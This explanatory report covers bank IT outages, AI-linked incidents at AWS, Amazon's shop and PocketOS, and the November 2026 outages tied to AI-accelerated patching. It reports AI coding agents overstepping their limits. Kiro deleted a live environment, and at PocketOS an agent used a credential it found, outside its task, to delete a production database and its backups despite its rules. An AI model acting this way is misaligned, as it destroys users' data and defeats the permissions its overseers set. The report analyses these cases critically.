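TSB says every account moved across "to the penny", and the Bank of England agrees that the data transferred successfully. Even so, about 60,000 customers, just over 1% of the total, had money added to or taken from their accounts late, partly because staff had to enter some branch transactions by hand. An outage that starts as a loss of access can therefore also damage the records when people work around it.

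### Barclays, January 2025

At 9:48 a.m. on Friday 31 January 2025, the last working day of the month, a fault began to slow Barclays' mainframe, the large central computer that handles its deposits, overdrafts and debit cards. Barclays traced the fault to the mainframe's operating system and ruled out a cyberattack. The app and online banking returned at 1:30 a.m. on Saturday. Problems resumed at 8 a.m. and largely ended by midday, but the mainframe was not stable until Sunday. Debit cards and cash machines kept working apart from short interruptions, so the bank was never completely shut.

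During the outage, 56% of online payments failed, but this figure covers only payments that customers attempted on Friday after logging in. According to Barclays, 5% of login attempts failed that day, and customers tried to make a payment after 17% of the successful ones. So out of every 100 login attempts, 5 failed and about 9 more ended in a failed payment. Most of the others involved no payment, perhaps because the customer only wanted to check a balance, which may have been out of date.

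Barclays UK's chief executive, Maru (2025), said in a letter that the outage had affected 45% of corporate clients but only 12% of retail and business customers, plus another 1% whom the bank had marked as vulnerable. The mainframe's supplier delivered a permanent fix three weeks after the outage.

### Which losses last for days?

The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, both fined RBS and TSB. The PRA reported its fines in *Prudential Regulation Authority fines Royal Bank of Scotland* (2014) and its *Final Notice* (2022) on TSB. *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019) gives the number of TSB customers who could not bank online.

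| Outage | UK customers affected | Worst disruption | Full recovery | Compensation | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank, 2012 | At least 6.5 million | About a week, or three weeks at Ulster Bank | About four weeks | £70.3 million, plus £460,000 to people who were not customers | £56 million |
| TSB, 2018 | Up to 1.9 million unable to bank online | About two weeks | Nearly eight months | £32.7 million | £48.65 million |
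| Barclays, 2025 | About 13% of retail and business customers | About a day | About two days | £5 million to £7.5 million expected | None mentioned in the bank's letters |

Barclays wrote its letters within ten weeks of the outage, when a fine was still possible. The regulators took more than two years to fine RBS and more than four to fine TSB. Compensation is also only part of what an outage costs a bank. Lunn reports that TSB's failure cost it £330 million in all, about ten times what it paid customers in compensation.

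An app outage is usually the shortest problem, because engineers can often restart the software or roll it back without changing the accounts. TSB's outage lasted for days because the bank had no earlier system to return to. Missing or unreliable records usually take longer to fix. At RBS, repairing the software was not enough to restore the missing entries, and a new day's transactions arrived before staff had finished processing the previous day's. If only the app is down, customers may still be able to pay by card or in a branch, but when balances are wrong, every way of paying becomes unreliable.

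### Could an outage start a bank run?

Banks lend out most of the money customers deposit. In a bank run, so many customers withdraw at once that the bank runs out of cash, even though its loans may be sound. An outage could start one if customers suspected that the bank had lost their money or was using a technical fault to hide financial trouble. TSB warned in 2019 that stories spread on social media faster than a bank can check them.

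But an outage also makes withdrawals harder while it lasts. The danger of a run is greater when some ways of moving money still work, or when service returns before customers trust the bank again.

Withdrawals by large depositors are the greatest danger. Suppose a bank holds £50 billion in deposits and can raise £10 billion at short notice. If a million customers each move £1,500 to another bank to cover a few weeks' spending, it loses £1.5 billion, which it can afford. If 200 companies each withdraw £50 million, they use up the whole £10 billion. An outage that mainly hits corporate clients, as at Barclays, could therefore be dangerous even if it affects relatively few customers.

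Banks can also run short of cash without any panic. Suppose a bank normally sends other banks £600 million a day and receives the same amount. If a fault stops only its outgoing payments, it ends the day with an extra £600 million, and the other banks are short of money they needed for their own payments. In Britain, smaller banks send many of their payments through a few large settlement banks, so a failure at one of these can spread. The FCA said that the RBS outage "could have affected financial stability" in this way.

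The best-known outage to cause a severe cash shortage happened at the Bank of New York in November 1985. A software fault stopped the bank from passing on government bonds to their buyers and collecting the money, while it still had to pay for the bonds coming in. It borrowed more than $20 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It had enough assets to secure the loan, so it was short of cash but not insolvent. The shortage did not require customers to panic, so the case is much stronger evidence that an outage can cause a cash shortage than that it can cause a run by frightened depositors.

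Regulation Tomorrow's *Treasury Committee letter to bank and building society CEOs* (2025) reports the Bank of England's view that an outage at one firm does not necessarily threaten financial stability, but an outage at a systemically important firm, or at several firms at once, could. Other banks can lend to a bank that runs short of cash, but this becomes harder if they share a supplier that has failed. A day-long fault at a supplier that several large banks share could therefore threaten the financial system more than a week-long failure at a bank the size of TSB.

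## Have AI tools already caused outages?

AI tools have caused outages, but the ones with good evidence were small. The best documented cases are a fault at AWS in December 2025, a run of outages at Amazon's online shop in March 2026, and the loss of a database at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. Much of the evidence comes from leaked documents, unnamed employees and companies defending their own products. The link to AI is close to certain for the PocketOS loss but only suspected for the largest outage, which was at Amazon's shop.

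### AWS and the Kiro agent, December 2025

Amazon launched Kiro, an AI agent that writes and changes software, in July 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro change a customer-facing system in mid-December, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the set of servers and settings a program runs on. Engineers often rebuild test environments this way because nobody depends on them, but a live service stays down until the rebuild finishes. The interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

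Amazon published a reply the next day, which GeekWire called an unusual public rebuttal. The company blamed the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, had failed, and only in one of the company's 39 regions. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customers contacted Amazon about the problem. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted.

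Corey Quinn, a consultant who advises companies on their AWS bills, objected to this way of counting. Quinn (2026) argued in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Cost Explorer had gone down for AWS's whole mainland China operation, while Amazon told The Decoder that the fault hit one of its two regions there. Either way, some customers could not look at their bills for half a day, which is far below a mid-severity failure.

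The Financial Times reported a second incident involving another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention" and that both outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But it also said the second incident had not touched a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that something failed, but only inside the company. The second case has no date and no named system, so there is too little evidence to count it.

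There is good evidence that Kiro took the damaging action in December. Amazon disputed most of the report but did not deny that the agent had made the change, and called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". There is much less evidence about what led to the deletion, because Amazon has not published its internal review. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. An engineer may have approved the deletion, perhaps without reading the request closely, or may have turned off authorisation requests. No public evidence shows which happened.

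AWS has since required peer review of access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not say who counts as a "peer", or whether the rule applies to an agent's access as well as an engineer's.

### Amazon's shop, March 2026

On Thursday 5 March 2026, shoppers on Amazon's website and app could not check out, see prices or open their account pages for about six hours. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), more than 22,000 people reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". The outage was one of four severe incidents at Amazon's shop in one week.

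Amazon discussed the outages at a meeting the following Tuesday. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault did widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. According to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the note, somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting (cited in Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The deletion alone proves little, because managers may have wanted to hide an embarrassing cause or may have decided that the first draft was wrong.

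In a second public reply, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated page on an internal wiki. Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

Internal figures help to separate the outages. NDTV, citing documents that Business Insider obtained, gives these details for two of them:

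| Date | What went wrong | Cause in Amazon's documents | Lost orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Wrong delivery times at checkout | The AI tool Q was part of the trigger | 120,000 |
| 5 March | The six-hour outage | Someone made a change without using the formal documentation and approval process | 6.3 million |

So the documents connect AI with about 2% of the orders lost on the two days. The 2 March incident is probably the one that Amazon admits involved an AI tool, although its reply gives no date. Some of the lost orders were probably only delayed.

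The outage of 5 March was large enough to be a mid-severity failure, though an online shop is not critical infrastructure in the usual sense. The link to AI remains a suspicion. An AI tool could have written the change that went live that day, or encouraged someone to skip the approval process, but the only public support for this is the general wording of a line that Amazon deleted. Commentators have still tended to treat the outage as an AI failure. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, uses the week's outages, including the six-hour one, as a lesson about deploying AI, though it also gives Amazon's denial.

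### Did Amazon make senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes?

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described experienced developers becoming quality filters for AI-generated code. Amazon said the report was false and that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

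Documents reported by Business Insider describe a different rule. For 90 days, anyone changing one of about 335 critical retail systems needed two reviewers and had to record the change in an approval tool. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, called this "controlled friction". The rule covered changes written with or without AI, so it is consistent with Amazon's denial. It is better supported than the senior-approval rule because the reports quote the document that set it out.

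A rule for all changes makes more sense than one for AI-assisted changes alone. According to the documents, the worst outage came from a change that bypassed the approval process, and the narrower rule might never have applied to it. The narrower rule would also depend on engineers declaring when they had used AI. But extra reviewers help only if they read what they approve. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an unnamed Amazon engineer who complained that people rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

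Amazon's guidance has since moved from approvals to how engineers should use AI in general. In April 2026, its retail division adopted six principles for AI engineering. One of them allows slower or more expensive systems in order "to maintain human understanding and traceability", according to Mint's *Amazon tells its engineers to avoid the 'bleeding edge'*. If engineers follow it, investigators should find it easier to determine whether AI contributed to future outages.

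On 27 October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its software engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, introduces it as the product of a debate among the company's most senior engineers. These engineers expect AI to be central to software engineering and urge colleagues to learn it as soon as possible, but they want teams to judge their work by long-term results. They call measures such as lines of code or tokens (the fragments of text that AI models process) "deeply flawed" and warn that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated.

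Usage targets matter for outages because they give engineers a reason to hand an agent work it doesn't need to do. Amazon's managers had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. By May 2026, employees were reportedly inflating their token counts with an internal agent that could deploy code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. No public evidence connects the target with the December deletion. Under Amazon's new guidance, an engineer's conclusion that the tools don't help is "a finding, not a failing", which should ease the pressure to use them. But Amazon has kept its usage figures because it finds that they still correlate well with results.

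Tom's Hardware's summary of the memo mentions no approval rule. The 90 days ended in June, and Amazon has not said publicly whether the requirement for two reviewers continued after that.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 the company had an AI agent doing routine work in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what followed:

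1. The agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the cloud provider that PocketOS used.
3. It looked for a token, a digital key that lets a program give Railway commands, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also carried the power to delete disks.
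4. It sent the command to delete the volume, which it had assumed would affect only the test system. The volume held the live database.

Railway did not ask for confirmation. It also stored the backups on the same volume as the database, so deleting the volume erased both. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The newest remaining backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

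When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. His customers were already working again from the old backup, with three months of records missing. The complete stoppage was therefore shorter than the 30 hours given in news reports such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, but the gap in the records lasted longer. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway eventually recovered the data.

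No other case has such strong evidence. Crane published the command that the agent sent, and Railway, which had reason to dispute his story, confirmed that such commands had deleted data immediately, with no way to undo the deletion. News coverage gave more attention to what Crane called the agent's confession that it had "guessed instead of verifying". The confession is weaker evidence than it appears, because a language model will produce a fluent explanation when asked, whether or not the explanation matches what led to the action.

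OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classifies the case as an AI incident because it harmed the company and its customers. The entry is machine-written and does not represent the OECD's official view, but the classification fits the OECD's definition. The failure was serious for one small company and its clients, but almost no one else noticed it.

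### Has this happened at a bank or a utility?

By the end of October 2026, there was no confirmed case of an AI tool causing a comparable outage at a bank, utility, telecoms firm or public body. AWS is critical infrastructure because so many other organisations run on it, but they can operate without Cost Explorer.

This is more reassuring about large failures than small ones. A bank can't hide a week without payments, and regulators investigate outages of that length, so an AI cause would have a fair chance of becoming public. But a bank that lost an internal system for an afternoon would have little reason to announce that an AI agent had deleted it. The public learned about Kiro from Amazon employees who talked to a newspaper, and about PocketOS from a founder who was furious with his suppliers.

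Financial firms can suffer this kind of deletion. In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion, including the copies in other Google regions. The fund recovered its data only because it kept a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), which does not mention AI. PocketOS had no backup beyond the reach of the command that deleted its data.

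### AI error or user error?

Amazon says the Kiro outage happened because the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and calls it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The Freedom of the Press Foundation similarly attributed the loss in the PocketOS case partly to a decision to give an agent access to the live system. Crane says nobody made that decision deliberately, because the agent found the key by itself. He also blames Railway's design more than he blames the agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

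One way to test a claim that an AI tool caused an outage is to ask whether an ordinary script or a human engineer with the same access would have done the same damage. If so, the AI made little difference.

Nolan describes a useful comparison, in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased a database with years of course records. AWS staff helped him restore it. Grigorev said that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish.

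| Incident | Would an ordinary script have done the same? | Would a human engineer? |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro at AWS | Only if someone had written the deletion into it | Possibly, but deleting a live system is a drastic way to fix a fault |
| Amazon's shop, 2 March | No, a search tool would have shown the old page and left the engineer to judge it | Quite possibly, if a colleague had trusted the same page |
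| PocketOS | No, it would have stopped with an error when the credentials failed | A careful one would have asked first, though a hurried one might have made the same guess |
| Grigorev's website | Yes, if it relied on the same faulty setup | Less likely, since a person deleting things by hand might have recognised the live database |

These answers are judgements, and the one about Kiro could change if Amazon published the engineer's instructions. "User error" would be fair if the engineer told the agent to rebuild the environment, because a script or a junior colleague would also have deleted it. If the engineer only asked it to fix a fault, the agent chose on its own to delete the environment.

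Amazon argues that the same thing "could occur with any developer tool" or by hand. Anyone with those permissions could have made the deletion, but the number of incidents depends on how often human engineers and AI agents would actually do so. Suppose a company handles a million repair tasks a year, and in 2% of them, or 20,000, whoever does the work has excessive permissions. If human engineers delete something live in one of every 10,000 of those 2%, the company has two incidents a year, compared with 20 if agents do so in one of every 1,000.

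Excessive permissions contributed to all 20 incidents, and correcting them would have prevented all 20, so the company could truthfully call every one an access problem. But 18 would not have happened if people had done the work instead of agents, so using agents also accounts for the rise from two incidents to 20. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the right comparison, but Amazon gave no figures to support its claim.

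Using an AI agent may also affect which permissions are granted. A programmer knows in advance which steps a script will take and can limit its access to what those steps need. Nobody knows exactly which steps an agent will choose, so it is tempting to give it all of its user's permissions. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. It also reported that the engineers in both incidents did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

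Amazon has also been more willing to blame its software when the software was not AI. When an AWS outage disrupted Netflix and Disney's theme parks in December 2021, the company said the trigger was an automated program meant to make its network more reliable (Fortune, 2021). It also blamed a defect in its automation for the much larger outage of October 2025. By that standard, an agent that deletes a live environment is at least part of the cause, even if an engineer gave it too much access. Quinn similarly complains that Amazon credits AI when the work goes well but blames its engineers' mistakes when it doesn't.

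The most useful fixes don't depend on settling who should pay for the damage. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a database volume. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that when a program issued the command to delete a volume, the deletion was immediate and permanent, whereas customers who deleted one through the website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway now allows 48 hours in both cases, which protects customers from mistakes by AI agents, faulty scripts and tired engineers.

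Written instructions to the agent are a weaker protection. Crane says his agent broke its safety rules, but the rule it quoted to him banned destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a disk at Railway is not a Git command. A sensible engineer would have understood that the rule's purpose also applied to disks, but the agent deleted the disk anyway. Nobody can list every dangerous command in advance, so Crane wants cloud providers to enforce the limits themselves, with keys that work only for their intended purpose and confirmations that an agent cannot complete alone.

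## Did AI play a part in the outages of November 2026?

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, seven large American organisations lost important computer systems, and many people suspected a common cause. AI probably played an indirect part in one of these failures, at the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence for the US government. The US director of national intelligence said the NSA's classified network went down after staff installed a patch, and researchers had used AI to help find the weaknesses the patch fixed. The other six organisations either gave a cause that does not involve AI or said too little for outsiders to judge.

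The Associated Press listed all seven outages in *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The causes below are the ones the organisations gave, including later corrections.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and related services worldwide, for almost 24 hours | A latent defect from July, exposed by extra load |
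| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The air traffic control network, which stopped departures for four to five hours | A faulty router installation |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and account access, for several hours | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Pilots' apps and crew messaging | A system outage, with no further detail |
| 17 November | Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
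| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | NSA | Its classified internal network | Scheduled routine maintenance |

The Microsoft and FAA failures were clearly mid-severity. The failures at Apple and Marriott would probably have attracted little notice in a quieter week.

### Microsoft 365, 12 November

Microsoft 365 is a package of email, calendar, chat and office programs. Users' requests first reach a gateway, a large group of servers that passes them to the right program. Microsoft runs two gateways of different designs so that if one has trouble, many programs can switch to the other.

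Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for the platform, published an explanation on 16 November, which Business Standard reported in detail. Microsoft released its final report soon afterward, and El Cronista (2026) summarised it. The failure developed in five steps:

1. In July, Microsoft began installing a fix on the servers of its primary gateway. The fix contained a latent defect, but it ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble.
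2. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, the chat program Teams switched from the other gateway to the primary one, which also handles Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Such switches are routine, but this one added load.
3. Nearly 14% of the primary gateway's capacity was already out of service because of an unrelated problem the day before.
4. At about 16:20 UTC, when American traffic was near its peak, the load triggered the defect and servers stopped responding.
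5. Automatic controls redirected users to healthy servers, which then became overloaded and failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

Lamanna applied the 80% figure to the whole gateway, while El Cronista applies it to the servers in North America.

The defect caused lock contention, as iTnews explains. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, and contention means that tasks pile up waiting for it. An example with invented numbers shows how the gateway could run for months and then collapse. Suppose each request holds the lock for a thousandth of a second, so a server can handle at most 1,000 requests a second, and normally receives 750. If 14% of the servers go out of service, each of the others receives about 870. If Teams instead adds 20% to the traffic while every server is working, each receives 900. A server can cope with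 either change alone, but both together bring it nearly 1,050 requests a second, so the queue grows by almost 50 every second until the server runs out of memory.

Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because its laboratories mostly used machines with fewer processor cores. Newer machines work on more tasks at once, so more tasks compete for the lock. The company had also released the fix in stages over several weeks. Staging would have contained the CrowdStrike error, which crashed computers almost immediately, but it could not reveal a defect triggered only by an unusual load.

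Microsoft first blamed high load, and its engineers took until 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, to establish that traffic had not risen and that the problem was missing servers. When they restarted servers, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again, much as the rush of lease renewals had done at AWS a year earlier. Mail servers outside Microsoft added to the traffic by repeatedly resending undelivered messages, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours*.

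The defect's age also slowed the repair. Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change made several months earlier, so engineers wrote an update that restored the old code. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. By 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours into the outage, they had reversed the change on part of the gateway. The main disruption ended at 16:10, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

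Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of units so that a fault in one stays there, but a "separate issue" defeated this protection and the fault spread around the world. Lamanna did not describe that issue, although it may have done more damage than the July defect. If the divisions had held, some regions would have lost email while others kept working. Teams and several other programs could move to the second gateway and recovered earlier, but Exchange Online could not. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans to make the divisions smaller and change how it redistributes traffic.

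Windows Central also says that every delayed email eventually arrived, but hospitals could not wait a day for some of them. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, family doctors' surgeries and community health services in Britain, and that some of them cancelled operations or could not send urgent cancer referrals. The article also cites an estimate by the consultancy Anderson Economic Group of about $7 billion in losses, or roughly $16 for each of the 430 million people who use Microsoft 365. The figure is plausible, but the lasting loss may be smaller because people could do much of Thursday's missed work on Friday or Monday.

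### The US air traffic network, 13 November

The FAA, which runs air traffic control in the United States, depends on a telecoms network that the contractor L3Harris owns and operates. The FAA is replacing the network's old copper lines with optical fibre. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford described the findings of a preliminary analysis to a House subcommittee on 1 December.

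On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. He tried again on 13 November and had more trouble. He did not know that a fault in the main fibre line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through". The router then flooded a backup copper line with signals, which spread through the rest of the network. Bedford had earlier put the rate at 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

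WHDH's *FAA leader to face Congress* reports that radar and radio signals became unreliable on both the main and backup lines at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. The flood had reached both sets of lines. The FAA stopped nearly all departures, and over three days the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

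The organisations involved disagree about the cause:

| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Bedford, for the FAA | The technician forced through a bad installation on a faulty fibre line |
| Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy | L3Harris misconfigured the router, which created a "loop of data" |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and the change from copper to fibre made this worse |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new device | The device worked as L3Harris had configured it |

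Duffy told senators that the failure was "our vendor's error" and that L3Harris's technicians in Arkansas lacked the equipment to watch for problems, according to WPXI. Antonio Neri, who runs Hewlett Packard Enterprise, also objected to the word "router". AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that he said the device converts signals between old and new parts of the network, and that L3Harris had switched on multicasting, a feature it did not need. Multicasting sends the same message to many recipients at once, so it could help explain a flood of messages.

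These explanations can all be partly true. L3Harris had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble, so incompatibility alone is unlikely to explain the failure. But a second device, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, also malfunctioned, and the broken line in Arkansas does not explain that. Most likely, the faulty line and the forced installation exposed a weakness that existed at other sites too. The FAA seems to have worried about this, since it disabled a suspect function on about 60 routers.

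Some people suspected SMART, a new AI tool for air traffic control that the FAA was reportedly expanding at the time. Duffy said it played no role. He had reason to defend his department's project, but L3Harris and Hewlett Packard Enterprise would have had reason to blame the tool if it had contributed, and neither did. The last comparable ground stop, in 2023, also raised fears of a cyberattack. The FAA later traced it to contract workers who had deleted critical files, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*.

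### JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA, 16–17 November

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, blamed its outage on "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems", meaning equipment on its own sites. The bank said customers still had access to their money, but some reported that their cards did not work at cash machines or that branches could not complete transactions, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. Transactions were back to normal by the evening, so the bank avoided a multi-day backlog like the one RBS faced in 2012.

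JPMorgan has not said publicly what the bug was or how it got there. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, citing Fox Business, reports that an FBI official said the bank had released new software earlier that day. Even if this is correct, the release could have been a security patch, a new feature or a repair to something else.

Apple said just as little. It blamed an internal update but did not say what the update was for.

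The NSA said that its network had suffered a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and that its most important work continued. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on Fox Business the same day that patching for PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, had caused some systems "to not come back up". He added, "That is what has happened at the NSA today." CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* quotes both statements, which are compatible because staff often install patches during scheduled maintenance.

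Clayton's statement is good evidence, since his office oversees the US intelligence agencies and he named a particular patch. But he spoke while the NSA was still restoring its network, and he had an interest in calming talk of an attack. He also said the PHP update came "about 10 days ago", but PHP's developers had released the main patch on 21 October, almost four weeks before the outage. He may have misremembered or meant a later update. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that on 23 October Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, described a related flaw that PHP's developers planned to fix in their next regular release.

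### The PHP alert in October

The PHP flaws are the clearest example of AI creating urgent work for operators. They let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Researchers at the security company Calif found them first and had a working attack by early August, using AI tools and their own expertise. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently, also with AI. Specialists had known about some of the underlying problems since 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit. A Wiz researcher said a human attacker could not have used the flaw.

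AI therefore turned an apparently harmless flaw into a dangerous one, rather than just speeding up a discovery that people were about to make. Anyone with similar tools might have done the same.

The developers and their partners spent about two months preparing a patch in private, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026). But a working attack tool appeared online before they released the patch, according to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the announcement and millions soon after. The US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to install the patch immediately or take their systems offline. On 26 October it gave civilian federal agencies three days to comply, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits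 observed* (2026).

Most of the attempted attacks seem to have failed. CrowdStrike had seen no successful ones by 23 October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* (2026). Fast patching may be why the attacks failed, so their failure doesn't prove the hurry was unnecessary.

The British government took 32 of its services offline, largely as a precaution while staff installed the update. This is stronger evidence that weaknesses found by AI can interrupt public services than any of the seven November outages, because the minister responsible told Parliament why the services were taken offline. But these shutdowns were deliberate, so staff could choose the moment and knew how to bring the services back. That makes a planned shutdown much less dangerous than a patch that unexpectedly stops a system.

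### Did operators have to patch too fast?

Several officials and experts thought that rushed patching explained other outages besides the NSA outage. They argued that AI tools find weaknesses faster than people did, so software makers release more patches. Attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs, then attack anyone who has not yet installed it. In their view, operators therefore install patches quickly, with less testing, and some of the patches stop important systems.

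There is good evidence for the first step. In May 2026, Microsoft engineers met to discuss Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model that was finding bugs faster than they could fix them. ProPublica, whose reporters saw a recording of the meeting, reports in *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* that the model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, a document-sharing program, in April alone. A manager described the work as "a mad dash".

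In November 2026, Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security company Qualys reported by Reuters (Vicens and Anand, 2026). Another company, VulnCheck, counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities across the industry in 2026, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them.

These counts don't show how many risky changes operators made. One patch can repair dozens of vulnerabilities, and no single organisation uses all the affected software. The totals also include vulnerabilities that people found without AI. Attackers are known to have used only about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities, so operators could test most patches at a normal pace if they knew which few were urgent, but they often have to guess.

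Still, more patches and less testing would each raise the risk of an outage. Suppose each patch a company installs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping an important service. With 60 patches in a month, the chance of at least one outage is about 0.6%. With 1,200 patches it is about 11%, and if rushed testing doubles the risk of each patch, it rises to about 21%. The risk figures are invented, and real patches come in bundles that staff can test together. But the example shows how outages could become much more common even if each patch stayed as safe as before.

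Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, said that AI helps companies find ten times as many vulnerabilities and that "when patching at scale, some can cause problems" (The Business Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, said AI was not yet as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. If he is right, patches will keep falling behind exploits. These are reasons to expect such outages, but none of the three identified a November failure caused by a rushed patch.

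Politicians went further. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patches were at times "creating short-term disruption in the way the system works". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said AI had created "enormous pressure" to patch everything at once, and saw "good reason to believe" that the disruptions were side effects of efforts to make systems safer. Clayton also attributed the outages in general to organisations patching and upgrading old systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. All three spoke in the week of 16 November, before the FAA presented its findings.

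The operators' own explanations support a much narrower claim:

- **A patch was the named cause.** This applies only to the NSA, and the statement came from Clayton, not from the agency.
- **The stated cause had nothing to do with patching.** The FAA failure began with the installation of new equipment.
- **The operator ruled out AI, but a patch may have been involved.** Microsoft belongs here, because it has not said what the July fix was for.
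- **The operator gave too little detail.** This covers JPMorgan, United, Apple and Marriott.

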